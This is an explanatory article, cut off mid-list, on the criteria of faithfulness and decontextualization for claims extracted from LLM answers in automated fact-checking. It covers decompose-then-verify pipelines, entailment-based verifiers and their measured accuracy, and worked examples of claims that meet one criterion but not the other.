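# Faithfulness and decontextualization: judging whether an extracted claim is supported and self-contained

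## Extracting claims from a text and checking them

Faithfulness and decontextualization are two criteria for judging claims that a program has extracted from a longer text. A claim here is a short declarative statement that someone can check on its own. It is faithful if the source text supports everything in it, and decontextualized, or self-contained, if it keeps its meaning without that text. The criteria come up mostly in automated fact-checking. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, produce long answers that contain errors, and a common way to find them is to break an answer into claims and look for evidence on each one.

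### Why checkers split a text

A long answer is rarely all true or all false. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had annotators break short biographies written by three commercial systems into single pieces of information. The average ChatGPT biography had about eight sentences and 35 pieces of information, and 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Those models are long obsolete, but the problem is not specific to them. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a text with one error in thirty claims gets a zero, the same score as a text with twenty-nine errors.

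Splitting a text into claims allows partial credit. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that it also shows where the error is and makes it easier to find relevant material for each claim. Locating the error is useful because a reader who knows only that an answer is 90% accurate can't tell which part to distrust.

### The decompose-then-verify pipeline

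Most systems of this kind follow a pattern that researchers call decompose-then-verify. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, divide it into four stages: decomposition, retrieval, verification and aggregation. Suppose a user asks about Rosalind Franklin and an LLM returns these two sentences:

> Rosalind Franklin was an English chemist. She worked at King's College London and won a Nobel Prize in 1962.

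The last part is false. Franklin died in 1958, and the 1962 prize for the structure of DNA went to Francis Crick, James Watson and Maurice Wilkins.

A program first cuts the text into its two sentences. An extractor, usually an LLM with written instructions and a few worked examples, then turns each sentence into claims:

1. Rosalind Franklin was English.
2. Rosalind Franklin was a chemist.
3. Rosalind Franklin worked at King's College London.
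4. Rosalind Franklin won a Nobel Prize in 1962.

The second sentence identifies its subject only as "She", so the extractor needs the first sentence to produce claims 3 and 4. Extractors differ in how much surrounding text they receive. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, an extractor that receives the user's question and an adjustable number of neighbouring sentences.

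The system then runs a separate search for each claim to find evidence, meaning documents that bear on whether the claim is true. Hu and colleagues, for instance, used the top three Wikipedia articles for one dataset and the top ten Google results for the others. Another model, the verifier, takes each claim with its evidence and returns a verdict. Here the evidence supports claims 1 to 3 but not claim 4. Some verifiers have a third option, such as the one in the *Stick to What You Know* (2026) pipeline, which labels a claim "Not known" when the evidence neither confirms nor refutes it, so that true but obscure claims aren't grouped with false ones.

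The last step combines the verdicts. FActScore rates a text by the share of its claims that are supported, so the answer, with three of four claims supported, scores 75%. Other systems give a single yes or no. They can require every claim to pass, as *MiniCheck* (2024) did when it tested splitting, or they can average the scores. Hu and colleagues accepted a text if the harmonic mean of the verifier's scores was above 0.5, because relying on the lowest score means one verifier mistake can get the whole text rejected.

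Newer systems rearrange these steps, largely to save money. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two of them. VeriFastScore is a single trained model that extracts and verifies all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips searches that look unnecessary. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and stores evidence for reuse. All three still produce a list of claims with a verdict on each, so a badly extracted claim affects their results in the same way as in the older design.

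Splitting is popular, but it is less clear that it makes verdicts more accurate. On claims from Wikipedia, Hu and colleagues found that the finest splitting method raised a weak verifier's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy over supported and unsupported cases) from 54.8% to 56.9%, but cut a stronger verifier's from 80.0% to 71.1%. They argue that every additional claim adds another chance of a poor search or a garbled extraction, and that a strong verifier gains too little from the simpler claims to make up for it. In the *MiniCheck* tests, splitting left GPT-4's performance almost unchanged at two to four times the cost. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found that splitting helped in their tests when each claim came with its own matching passage of evidence, but that repeating the same documents for every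 claim brought no gain and often did harm. The better argument for splitting is therefore that it helps locate errors.

### Three comparisons

The verifier in the Franklin example tested factuality by comparing claims with evidence to check whether they were true of the world. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for two other comparisons that look much like this one.

One test compares an extracted claim with the text it came from, called its source text. For claim 4, the source text is the LLM's answer, and the claim passes because the answer contains that statement. The other test compares a model's whole output with a document the model received. This could be a summary compared with the article it condenses, or an answer compared with the passages that a search step supplied. Answering from such passages is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A mismatch in the first test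 means the checking system made a mistake, while a mismatch in the second means the system being checked did.

Faithfulness of either sort can come apart from truth. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the case of a news article about a London mayoral contest that never mentions the year. One model's summary placed the election, correctly, in 2016. The date is true and the article does not support it. For extracted claims all four combinations are possible, as the Franklin answer shows:

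| Claim | Does the answer support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin was a chemist. | Yes | Yes |
| Franklin won a Nobel Prize in 1962. | Yes | No |
| Franklin never won a Nobel Prize. | No | Yes |
| Franklin won two Nobel Prizes. | No | No |

The 1962 claim is faithful to a false text, which is what a fact-checker needs from its extractor. The claim that Franklin never won the prize is harmful even though it is true. An extractor that silently corrects the answer like this removes the LLM's error from the record and raises the score from 75% to 100%. Wanner and colleagues also leave it to the verifier, not the extractor, to decide whether a claim agrees with outside knowledge.

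Part of the confusion arises because no program can consult the world directly. Min and colleagues therefore define support relative to a knowledge source that users trust, in their case Wikipedia. Wanner and colleagues note that a checker working from a body of fiction would accept that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Mechanically, all three comparisons test whether one text supports another, and tests of faithfulness and factuality differ only in the choice of supporting text.

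### Entailment and the models that judge it

Support is usually defined as entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Franklin worked at King's College London" entails "Franklin worked at a college" but not "Franklin taught at King's College London", even if that is plausible.

A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier trained to predict whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The claim being checked is the hypothesis. The premise is the retrieved evidence when testing factuality and the source text when testing faithfulness. An LLM judge is a general-purpose LLM prompted to grade the claim against a stated criterion. Judges are cheap and flexible, but *DecomposeRL* (2026) lists known biases, including a preference for longer answers and for the judge's own output.

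A bigger risk is that the judge applies the wrong criterion. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which a judge compares a model's answer to a question with a short reference answer. Under a faithfulness rule, an answer fails if any claim in it lacks support in the reference. Under a factual-correctness rule, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails under the first rule but passes under the second.

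Human annotators labelled 900 answers for factual correctness. On the 300 that came from one small model, Mistral-7B, GPT-5.4 with a faithfulness-style prompt wrongly flagged 144 answers and missed no bad ones. Its agreement with the annotators was 0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a prompt about factual correctness, it wrongly flagged 40, missed 17, and reached 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement on the same answers barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.71, and the researchers do not know why the first prompt affected the two models so differently. Over all 900 answers, an NLI model at its standard threshold made 474 errors, compared with 385 for GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness-style prompt. All but six of the NLI model's errors were false alarms, because entailment from a reference cannot distinguish an unsupported truth from an unsupported falsehood. Valjakka and colleagues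 still accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and RAG, where the point is to stay within the supplied text.

### Coverage and atomicity

A list of claims can also omit checkable information from the source text, even when each claim is faithful. Coverage is the share of that information that the claims capture. If the extractor drops claim 4, the three remaining claims are all faithful and true, so the Franklin answer scores three out of three even though claim 4 was never checked. Loss of detail has a similar effect. An extractor could turn Metropolitansky and Larson's example sentence, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", into the claim that the flag has numerous stars and stripes. That claim follows from the sentence but leaves the numbers unchecked.

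Even extracting every claim from an answer does not show what the answer leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges answers containing only half of what a reference answer contained. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of these answers as partial when it split the answer into claims and checked each against the reference, and 87% when it split the reference instead and looked for each piece in the answer.

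Atomicity means that a claim states only one fact, and it affects the score directly. If each sentence of the Franklin answer is treated as a single claim, the score is one out of two. If only the second sentence is split, the same text scores two out of three, and if both are split, it scores three out of four. Wanner and colleagues observed the same effect on a large scale when they ran several extraction methods over one set of machine-written biographies. The average number of claims per biography that were supported by their source sentences ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 depending on the method, and the biographies' factuality scores also changed.

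Metropolitansky and Larson argue that there is no rule for when to stop splitting claims, and they leave atomicity out of their criteria. Their example is the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban, which divides naturally into one claim per state. But those claims could be split again, into "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban", then "California has implemented a ban", and eventually "California exists". They add that finer splitting has not reliably improved fact-checking, which fits the results of Hu and colleagues. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise found that some verifiers did not perform best at the level of detail their extractor produced.

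Others keep the criterion and define when to stop splitting. Wanner and colleagues use Bertrand Russell's definition of an atomic fact as a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2025), in *Claim Extraction for Fact-Checking*, count a claim as atomic if a relation-extraction model finds at most one relation in it. Such rules make atomicity measurable, but people do not arrive at them on their own. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents and revised them several times, but human and LLM annotators still disagreed widely about how finely to split the text. They attribute part of this disagreement to a conflict between keeping facts short and making them self-contained, because adding the context a fact needs to stand alone tends to make it longer.

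That dependence matters even when the list is complete and sensibly divided. In *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking veterinary answers, a manual review of 120 extractions found problems in 11. Five had slightly changed the meaning of the original, and two had left a reference such as a pronoun unresolved. The effect on the scores was small in that setting, but the two faults need separate checks. The first is whether the source text supports the claim, and "Franklin never won a Nobel Prize" fails it. The second is whether someone who had only the claim would take it to mean what it meant in the text. "She worked at King's College London" fails the second check. The answer supports it, but no search could confirm or refute it as written, because thousands of women have worked there.

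## What each criterion requires, and why neither implies the other

Faithfulness is simple to define: the source text has to entail the claim. It takes more care to define what makes a claim self-contained. Much of the later work builds on a definition by Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, who studied how to rewrite single Wikipedia sentences so that they stand alone. They begin with a sentence and its context, meaning the sentences that come before it. A rewritten sentence is a valid decontextualization of the original if it meets two conditions:

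1. A reader can interpret it in the empty context, with no other sentences before it.
2. Its truth-conditional meaning in the empty context is the same as that of the original sentence in its context.

A sentence's truth-conditional meaning is what would have to be the case for it to be true. "She worked at King's College London", from the Franklin answer, fails the first condition because a reader can't tell who "She" is without the rest of the answer. "Rosalind Franklin worked at King's College London" meets both. If a program wrongly replaced "She" with "Marie Curie", the result would meet the first condition but fail the second, because the sentence would no longer mean what it meant in the answer.

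### What a sentence states and what it suggests

The words of a sentence rarely determine its truth conditions by themselves, so readers fill in the rest from context. Linguists call the completed statement the explicature, a term from relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's account of how people interpret one another. Choi and colleagues quote the linguist Betty Birner's description of this process, in which readers work out what pronouns and words like "here" and "later" refer to and which sense an ambiguous word has. Readers also make "bridging" inferences, supplying links that the writer left out.

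In the example from *Decontextualization*, Susan asks whether the Croatian national football team has ever won the FIFA World Cup. Jon replies that "their best result thus far" was reaching the 2018 final, which they lost 4-2 to France. The explicature of his reply is that Croatia's best result thus far in the World Cup was reaching that final and losing it. It replaces "their" with "Croatia's" and adds the competition through a bridging inference. Susan also learns that Croatia has never won. Choi and colleagues treat this as an implicature, something a speaker conveys without stating it, and their definition does not require a decontextualized sentence to preserve it.

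They exclude implicatures on purpose, following a distinction in linguistics that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. Excluding them also makes practical sense, because an implicature usually depends on the question that prompted the sentence, and a sentence standing alone has no such question. The Croatia example is slightly awkward because anyone who knows that winning a final beats losing one can deduce the answer from Jon's sentence. In a clearer case, a reporter asks whether a drug has side effects, and a company doctor replies that one volunteer left the trial after three weeks. The reply suggests that the drug made the volunteer ill, but it would still be true if the volunteer had left because of a house move.

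Excluding implicatures is a drawback for fact-checking, because a text can mislead through what it suggests even when everything it states is true. A list of faithful, self-contained claims from such a text would pass every check. If an extractor wrote the suggestion down as a claim ("The volunteer left because of side effects"), the claim would be unfaithful because the source text doesn't entail it. Choi and colleagues still expect a decontextualized sentence to be a useful step towards working out implicatures.

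Their definition also assumes that the time, place and culture of writing and reading stay fixed, so "thus far" can stay in the Croatia sentence. This assumption is convenient for rewriting Wikipedia but too lenient for fact-checking, where months may pass before anyone looks at a claim. "The trial ended last month" would count as self-contained under this rule, although the month it refers to depends on the date.

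### One source text, four claims

Consider an invented source text of two sentences:

> Ana Ruiz joined the Delta drug trial in March 2025. She left after three weeks.

An extractor could produce claims with any combination of the two properties:

| Claim | Is it faithful? | Is it self-contained? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz left the Delta drug trial after three weeks. | Yes | Yes |
| She left after three weeks. | Yes | No |
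| Ana Ruiz left the Delta drug trial after three months. | No | Yes |
| She left after three months. | No | No |

"She left after three weeks" is copied word for word from the source text, so it could hardly be more faithful. But it is useless to a fact-checker because, like "She worked at King's College London", it doesn't say who "she" is.

By contrast, "Ana Ruiz left the Delta drug trial after three months" is clear on its own, but the source text contradicts it. If the trial's records show that Ruiz left after three weeks, the verifier will mark the claim false, and the extractor's mistake will be attributed to the source text. If the records show three months, the extractor has silently corrected the source text, as in the Franklin example. "She left after three months" is both unclear and unfaithful to the source text, and filling in the names would fix only the lack of clarity.

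Real extractors can also score well on one criterion and worse on the other. Ullrich and colleagues had people grade claims that five systems extracted from Wikipedia passages. One small model's claims scored 0.95 for decontextualization but 0.79 for faithfulness, so at least 16% of its claims passed on decontextualization and failed on faithfulness. Some of those failures may have been mild, because only the top faithfulness grade counted as a pass. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.96 and 0.93 on the same passages, so even in that older generation of models, the gap was much smaller for a stronger extractor.

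The gap can also depend on the instructions. Metropolitansky and Larson ran several extraction methods on one model, GPT-4o. The source text entailed 99.2% of the claims extracted with VeriScore and 89.1% of those extracted with DnD, a method introduced in *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024). Yet the two methods scored within one percentage point of each other on Metropolitansky and Larson's measure of decontextualization.

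More recent figures show the opposite failure. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) extracted claims from peer reviews of machine-learning papers. An LLM judge rated 89% of the claims from the chosen extractor, the small model Qwen3-4B, as expressing the same proposition as a claim on a reference list. Another judge rated only 52% of the extractor's claims as self-contained. So at least 36% matched a reference claim but could not stand alone. Matching a reference list is only a rough substitute for faithfulness, which *Peerify* defines as a separate criterion but reports no scores for. Still, the gap is so large that it is hard to treat a claim's agreement with its source as a sign that the claim can stand alone.

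### The logic in symbols

Notation makes the relation between the criteria exact. The argument below is a reconstruction that the literature does not set out in this form, but the notation has precedents. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) write the explicature of a sentence as a function of the sentence and its context, as part of their framework for testing whether sources support generated text. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) use a similar symbol for the meaning of a claim given the user's prompt and the model's response.

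Let T be the source text and k a claim. M(k,T) is the meaning of k for someone who reads it together with T, and M(k) is its meaning for someone who reads it alone. The criteria are then:

- **Faithfulness:** T entails M(k,T).
- **Self-containment:** M(k) exists, and M(k) = M(k,T).

The equals sign means that the two readings have the same truth conditions. If both criteria hold, M(k) can take the place of M(k,T) in the definition of faithfulness, which gives:

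- **Result:** T entails M(k).

In other words, the source text supports what a later reader will understand by the claim. A fact-checking system needs this because its search engine and verifier usually receive the claim without the source text.

Neither criterion alone guarantees this result. For "She left after three weeks", T entails M(k,T), but M(k) does not exist. For "Ana Ruiz left the Delta drug trial after three months", M(k) exists and equals M(k,T), but T does not entail it. Each claim meets one criterion and fails the other, so neither criterion implies the other.

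Reading k together with T means using T only to settle references and word senses. If readers could also use T to correct a claim, changing "three months" to "three weeks" to match the source text, they would find every claim faithful. T cannot always settle a reference. For example, "The sponsor apologised" has no definite meaning even when read with the Ruiz text, which mentions no sponsor. Rashkin and colleagues assign the value NULL to such sentences, and a claim with no M(k,T) fails both criteria.

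T can entail M(k) even when the claim is not self-contained. Rashkin and colleagues give the example "George Harrison was 25 years old". In a conversation about Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, this means that he was 25 when the album came out. Read alone, it means at most that he was 25 at some point, which is true of everyone who lives to that age. A source that supports the fuller statement also supports the weaker one. Rashkin and colleagues still do not count the sentence as standalone, because it lacks its historical context.

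Self-containment has to require that a claim's meaning when read alone, M(k), equals its meaning in the source text, M(k,T), because a checker uses the verdict on M(k) to judge the source text. If the evidence shows that M(k) is false and T entails M(k), then T contains an error, and the checker can fairly blame it. If M(k) is true, the checker can credit T only if M(k) entails M(k,T). The fact that Harrison was once 25 doesn't establish his age when the album appeared, so a reading that weak gives T credit it doesn't deserve. A reading that is too broad can bring undeserved blame, as when Metropolitansky and Larson's claim "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out that he took that view in a podcast about electric vehicles.

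### A claim that reads well and means something else

A claim that has a clear but wrong meaning when read alone is much harder to spot than an unresolved pronoun. Wanner and colleagues include one in the worked examples in their DnD prompt. The source paragraph is about Stephen Miller, an adviser to Donald Trump, and one sentence says that people have described him as the architect of Trump's immigration policies. One of the claims listed under that sentence is "Miller has been described as an architect."

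In the context of the paragraph, "Miller" is Stephen Miller and "architect" means someone who designs policy, so the claim is true to the source. Without the paragraph, the natural reading is that someone called Miller designs buildings. The claim's meaning in context, M(k,T), therefore differs from its meaning alone, M(k). T entails M(k,T) but not M(k), so the claim is faithful but not self-contained.

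Metropolitansky and Larson adapted the example by imagining that a search on the short claim finds a building architect named John Miller. The verifier would mark the claim as supported. That verdict would also happen to fit the original sentence, since people have described Stephen Miller as the architect of those policies, but the evidence would be about a different man. Adding the first name would not be enough, because "Stephen Miller has been described as an architect" still sounds like a statement about buildings. The claim also needs to mention the immigration policies.

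A check on the words alone can easily pass the Miller claim. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues, for instance, define decontextualization as being self-contained and not relying on unresolved references such as "the method" or "Figure 1". The Miller claim contains a name, a verb and an ordinary noun, none of which looks unresolved. A judge who sees only the claim can establish that M(k) exists, but has to know what the claim meant in the source text to tell whether M(k) equals M(k,T). A faithfulness check will also miss the problem if the judge interprets the claim using the source text, because the source supports the claim on that reading. The claim can then pass both checks and still mislead later readers.

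Older guidelines for human annotators have the same gap. In *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking* (Wright, Wadden and colleagues, 2022), annotators rated machine-written biomedical claims on several criteria, including decontextualization and faithfulness. A claim passed on decontextualization if people could interpret it alone and adding the original context did not alter its meaning. It failed if nobody could interpret it meaningfully without that context. The Miller claim fits neither description, because people can interpret it alone but the context alters its meaning.

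One of their published examples seems to illustrate this gap. The source sentence links experimental models of osteoarthritis (OA) to joint damage and pain behaviour comparable to the clinical disease. The generated claim was "OA is associated with joint pathology and pain behaviour comparable to clinical OA." It passed on decontextualization and received four out of five for faithfulness, a grade for correct claims that leave something out. It failed only on atomicity. A reader who has the source sentence can take the first "OA" to mean the experimental version, but without that sentence the claim compares a disease with itself. This is a single case, and the annotators may have had other reasons for their grades, but one would expect these grades if they had used the source sentence to fill in the missing words.

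A missing qualifier can have the same effect as a missing reference. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) discusses a sentence that gives France's population as 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. The extractor RefChecker, which writes claims as subject-relation-object triples, turns part of this into "France", "has population of", "64.5 million". The triple contains no pronoun and looks complete, but it has no date and, read alone, seems to include the overseas departments. RefChecker puts the year and the exclusion into separate triples, which keeps the information in the full list but doesn't help a verifier that receives one triple at a time.

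Even a full name may be ambiguous. Gunjal and Durrett argue that replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough for fact-checking, because more than one person has that name, and that the claim should specify the Swedish footballer. Likewise, George Town could be a city in the Cayman Islands or in Malaysia. How much a claim has to spell out therefore depends on what its readers already know. Choi and colleagues made no explicit assumption about readers' knowledge and told their annotators to use their best judgement.

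Knowledgeable readers can also understand a claim that looks incomplete. The annotators for Wright and colleagues passed "The herbicide inhibits EPSPS in the shikimate pathway", which never names the herbicide. A search for unresolved references would flag "the herbicide", but a plant scientist would recognise glyphosate from the description. So a check on the words alone can reject a claim whose meaning is intact, and it can also accept one whose meaning has changed, such as the Miller claim. M(k) is always the meaning for some assumed reader. For a fact-checking system, that reader is a search engine and a verifier that may have no information about where the claim came from.

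### Does decontextualization already include faithfulness?

One objection to treating the criteria as independent is that decontextualization may already require faithfulness. Choi and colleagues' second condition requires a sentence to keep its meaning, so if a program changes "three weeks" to "three months", the result should fail on decontextualization as well. Any claim that passed on decontextualization would then already be faithful, and a separate test of faithfulness would be redundant.

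The objection is correct for the task that Choi and colleagues studied, where the starting sentences came straight from Wikipedia pages. A text entails each of its own sentences, read in context, unless it merely quotes or later retracts them. A valid decontextualization has the same meaning as the sentence it replaces, so the text entails the decontextualization too. In the Ruiz example, "Ana Ruiz left the Delta drug trial after three months" is indeed an invalid decontextualization of "She left after three weeks".

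Claim extraction removes the guarantee, because a model may have written the claim that is being decontextualized. Suppose an extractor misreads the Ruiz text and produces "She left after three months", and a later step fills in the names. The result is a valid decontextualization of the extracted claim because it preserves that claim's meaning, including the error. Gunjal and Durrett's definition allows this. It requires a rewritten claim to mean, when read alone, what the extracted claim meant in context, but it doesn't require the extracted claim to be correct. They describe their requirement as equivalent to that of Choi and colleagues.

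The same distinction applies when someone judges a finished claim without knowing how it was produced. In Wright and colleagues' wording, a claim is decontextualized if adding the original context does not alter its meaning. A reader who compares "Ana Ruiz left the Delta drug trial after three months" with the Ruiz text can see that the claim is wrong, but the text does not change what "three months" means. Judging decontextualization involves comparing two readings of the same claim, while judging faithfulness involves comparing the claim with the text that is supposed to support it. Both comparisons use the source text, which is probably why they are easy to confuse.

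Merging the criteria into one test, whether T entails M(k), is a more appealing alternative but has three problems. The merged test would reject the Miller claim and the claim about three months, and it is closer to what a later reader cares about than either criterion alone. But it would accept the claim that George Harrison was 25, which is too weak to be worth checking. It is also hard to apply, because a judge who can see both texts has to ignore the source when interpreting the claim and then use it when looking for support. Finally, a failed test would not show what to repair. Adding words from the source would fix the Miller claim, but the claim about three months would still be wrong with any amount of added context.

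## Testing whether a claim is supported by its source

A faithfulness test takes five steps:

1. Choose the premise, meaning the part of the source text that the verifier will receive.
2. Pair the premise with one claim, which serves as the hypothesis.
3. Have the verifier label or score the pair.
4. If the verifier returns a score, compare it with a threshold to get a yes or no.
5. Average the results over all the claims.

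A verifier might return a score of 0.97 when given the Ruiz text as the premise and "Ana Ruiz left the Delta drug trial after three weeks" as the hypothesis. That is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the claim counts as faithful. If 90 of an extractor's 100 claims pass, its entailment rate is 90%. In Metropolitansky and Larson's tests, changing the premise removed more errors than changing the verifier.

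### From labels to a rate

An NLI model has three labels, but a faithfulness test needs only "supported" and "unsupported". *MiniCheck* counts both "contradiction" and "neutral" as unsupported, partly because outright contradictions are rare in its test data. It sets the threshold at the midpoint of the score range to avoid tuning it for each new dataset. Most verifiers return scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold barely affect accuracy.

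If the source is too long for the verifier, the program cuts it into chunks, tests the claim against each one and keeps the highest score. This works only if a single chunk contains all the evidence for the claim. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) split documents into chunks of 500 tokens (word pieces), even though the verifier could read them whole. Among claims whose wording drew on more than one chunk, over 10% of verdicts changed from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets. Fewer than 5% changed the other way.

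The verifier's mistakes also carry over into the average. Let p be the true share of faithful claims, a the share of faithful claims that the verifier accepts, and b the share of unfaithful claims that it rejects. The reported entailment rate r is then:

r = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of supported claims (a = 0.95) and rejects 80% of unsupported ones (b = 0.80). A perfect extractor would score only 95%, and one with 10% unfaithful claims would score 87.5%. Anyone who knows a and b can solve the equation for p, the true share of supported claims, but a and b don't carry over reliably from one dataset to another. For two of the best verifiers that Godbole and Jia tested, a and b differed by more than 20 percentage points on 7 of 14 datasets. They therefore advise people to check a verifier against human labels on their own kind of text.

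The bias grows when a text counts as supported only if all its claims are. On a set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the error rate by up to 12.9 percentage points for individual claims and up to 29.8 points for whole summaries.

### NLI models, alignment models and LLM judges

The cheapest option is an off-the-shelf NLI model. These models learn from standard datasets of labelled sentence pairs, and *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that the first researchers to apply them to summaries, in 2019, found that this training transferred poorly. *MiniCheck* introduced the LLM-AggreFact benchmark and confirmed the weakness there. Each example in the benchmark has one or more documents, a claim, and a label for whether the documents support the claim (*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*). An NLI model with 11 billion parameters averaged 61.0% balanced accuracy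 on LLM-AggreFact, where guessing would score 50%.

Alignment models take the same inputs but have broader or more specialised training. AlignScore (2023) is a small language model (355 million parameters) trained on 4.7 million text pairs from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains that AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the text under test into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's best score and averages those scores. AlignScore reached 70.4% on LLM-AggreFact.

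The models in *MiniCheck* needed far less data because GPT-4 wrote difficult training examples for them. One of its two methods starts by splitting a claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together, then turns all the sentences into a document that supports the claim. To create an unsupported example, one sentence is left out and the document is rewritten, and GPT-4 checks the result. A model trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 NLI examples scored 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, at less than 1/400 of the cost. Newer systems have passed all of these 2024 scores.

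LLM judges need no special training, but Valjakka and colleagues found that they can depend heavily on their prompt. The judge in *HalluScan* (2026) splits a response into claims and assesses each one against "the provided context and general knowledge". A judge with those instructions could accept a true claim that the source never makes, even though the result is called a faithfulness score. A prompt for testing extraction therefore has to rule out outside knowledge.

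### How accurate current verifiers are

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 LLMs with a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. The best LLM, OpenAI's o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt, scored 88.7 on macro F1, a measure out of 100 that gives the supported and unsupported labels equal weight. MiniCheck scored 81.2. The gap was small on the LLM-AggreFact examples (85.4 against 82.0) and much larger on datasets that require several steps of reasoning.

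They also found that about 16% of their initial examples had wrong or ambiguous labels. Before they cleaned the data, MiniCheck scored 73.4 and o1, without worked examples, scored 72.7. Afterwards, o1 scored 85.4 and MiniCheck 81.2. The cleaning may have favoured LLMs somewhat, since annotators inspected only examples where the answer from at least one of four LLMs differed from the label, but the ranking excluded those four. *FaithLens* (2025) later used the cleaned labels.

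By 2026 the top of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard belonged to "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of generating text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list the five best on 15 November 2026, with average balanced accuracies from 78.5% to 79.5%. Their own system, which they sell, combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier LLM and reached 79.5% on the full test. On a sample of 2,992 claims, they also ran the frontier LLM alone:

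| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier LLM alone | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The averages are too close to rank these systems with confidence. GauntletScore's lead over the frontier LLM was not statistically significant, and Hobbs and Hinson warn that gaps of about a point mean little. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) also reports close averages across the 11 datasets, in a smaller comparison with only 45 claims per dataset. A decision model scored 73.3%, and a frontier LLM scored 73.8% or 74.1%, depending on its setting.

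The models differ much more in the kinds of errors they make than in their average scores. Each decision model accepted about a third of the unsupported claims, which would inflate the score of a careless extractor. The frontier LLM rejected a fifth of the supported claims, so a careful extractor would score too low. Godbole and Jia had seen the same pattern in older models, where two verifiers with similar balanced accuracy often flagged different claims.

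Scores near 80% probably understate how well these systems judge extracted claims. Some of the apparent errors are faulty labels, as the jump in o1's score after cleaning suggests. The benchmark also mostly compares summaries and answers with long documents, whereas an extracted claim usually reuses the words of a sentence or two. But in Godbole and Jia's tests on summaries and long answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared most of their wording with the source. An example of such a claim is one that changes "three weeks" to "three months".

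### Why the premise matters

Testing a claim against only the sentence it came from can make a supported claim look unsupported when the extractor has added context. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, the source sentence is "However, it was not implemented until 1998." An earlier sentence shows that "it" is the programming language Plankalkül, so the correct extraction is "The programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998."

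The NLI model they tried labelled this claim neutral, and given its premise the label was right. Nothing in the sentence alone says what "it" refers to, or that Plankalkül is a programming language. The wider text does entail the claim. A few variants, the last two invented here, show how the choice of premise changes the result:

| Claim | Does the sentence alone entail it? | Do the sentence and its context entail it? |
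|---|---|---|
| It was not implemented until 1998. | Yes | Yes |
| The programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. | No | Yes |
| The programming language Fortran was not implemented until 1998. | No | No |
| The programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 2008. | No | No |

When the premise is the sentence alone, the only claim that passes is the one that keeps the pronoun, which no fact-checker could use. Claims that replace the pronoun fail whether the replacement is right or wrong, so an extractor could raise its score by leaving every pronoun in place. Adding the context to the premise separates the correct claim from the two errors.

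The premise may also need to include the user's question. If someone asks when Plankalkül was first implemented and the answer is just "Not until 1998", the subject appears only in the question. In general, the premise should contain everything the extractor was allowed to use, because legitimate additions will look invented if their source is missing.

### Four extractors on BingCheck

Metropolitansky and Larson tested these choices on BingCheck, a set of 396 long answers that Microsoft Copilot wrote from web search results. They ran four extractors, all on GPT-4o:

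- **Claimify**, their own method, first removes content that nobody could check, then deals with ambiguous wording, and finally splits each sentence into claims.
- **DnD** splits a sentence and adds context to the resulting claims in a single prompt.
- **SAFE** splits a sentence with an extended version of FActScore's prompt and adds context in a second prompt.
- **VeriScore** uses one prompt to decide whether a sentence contains anything checkable and to write self-contained claims.

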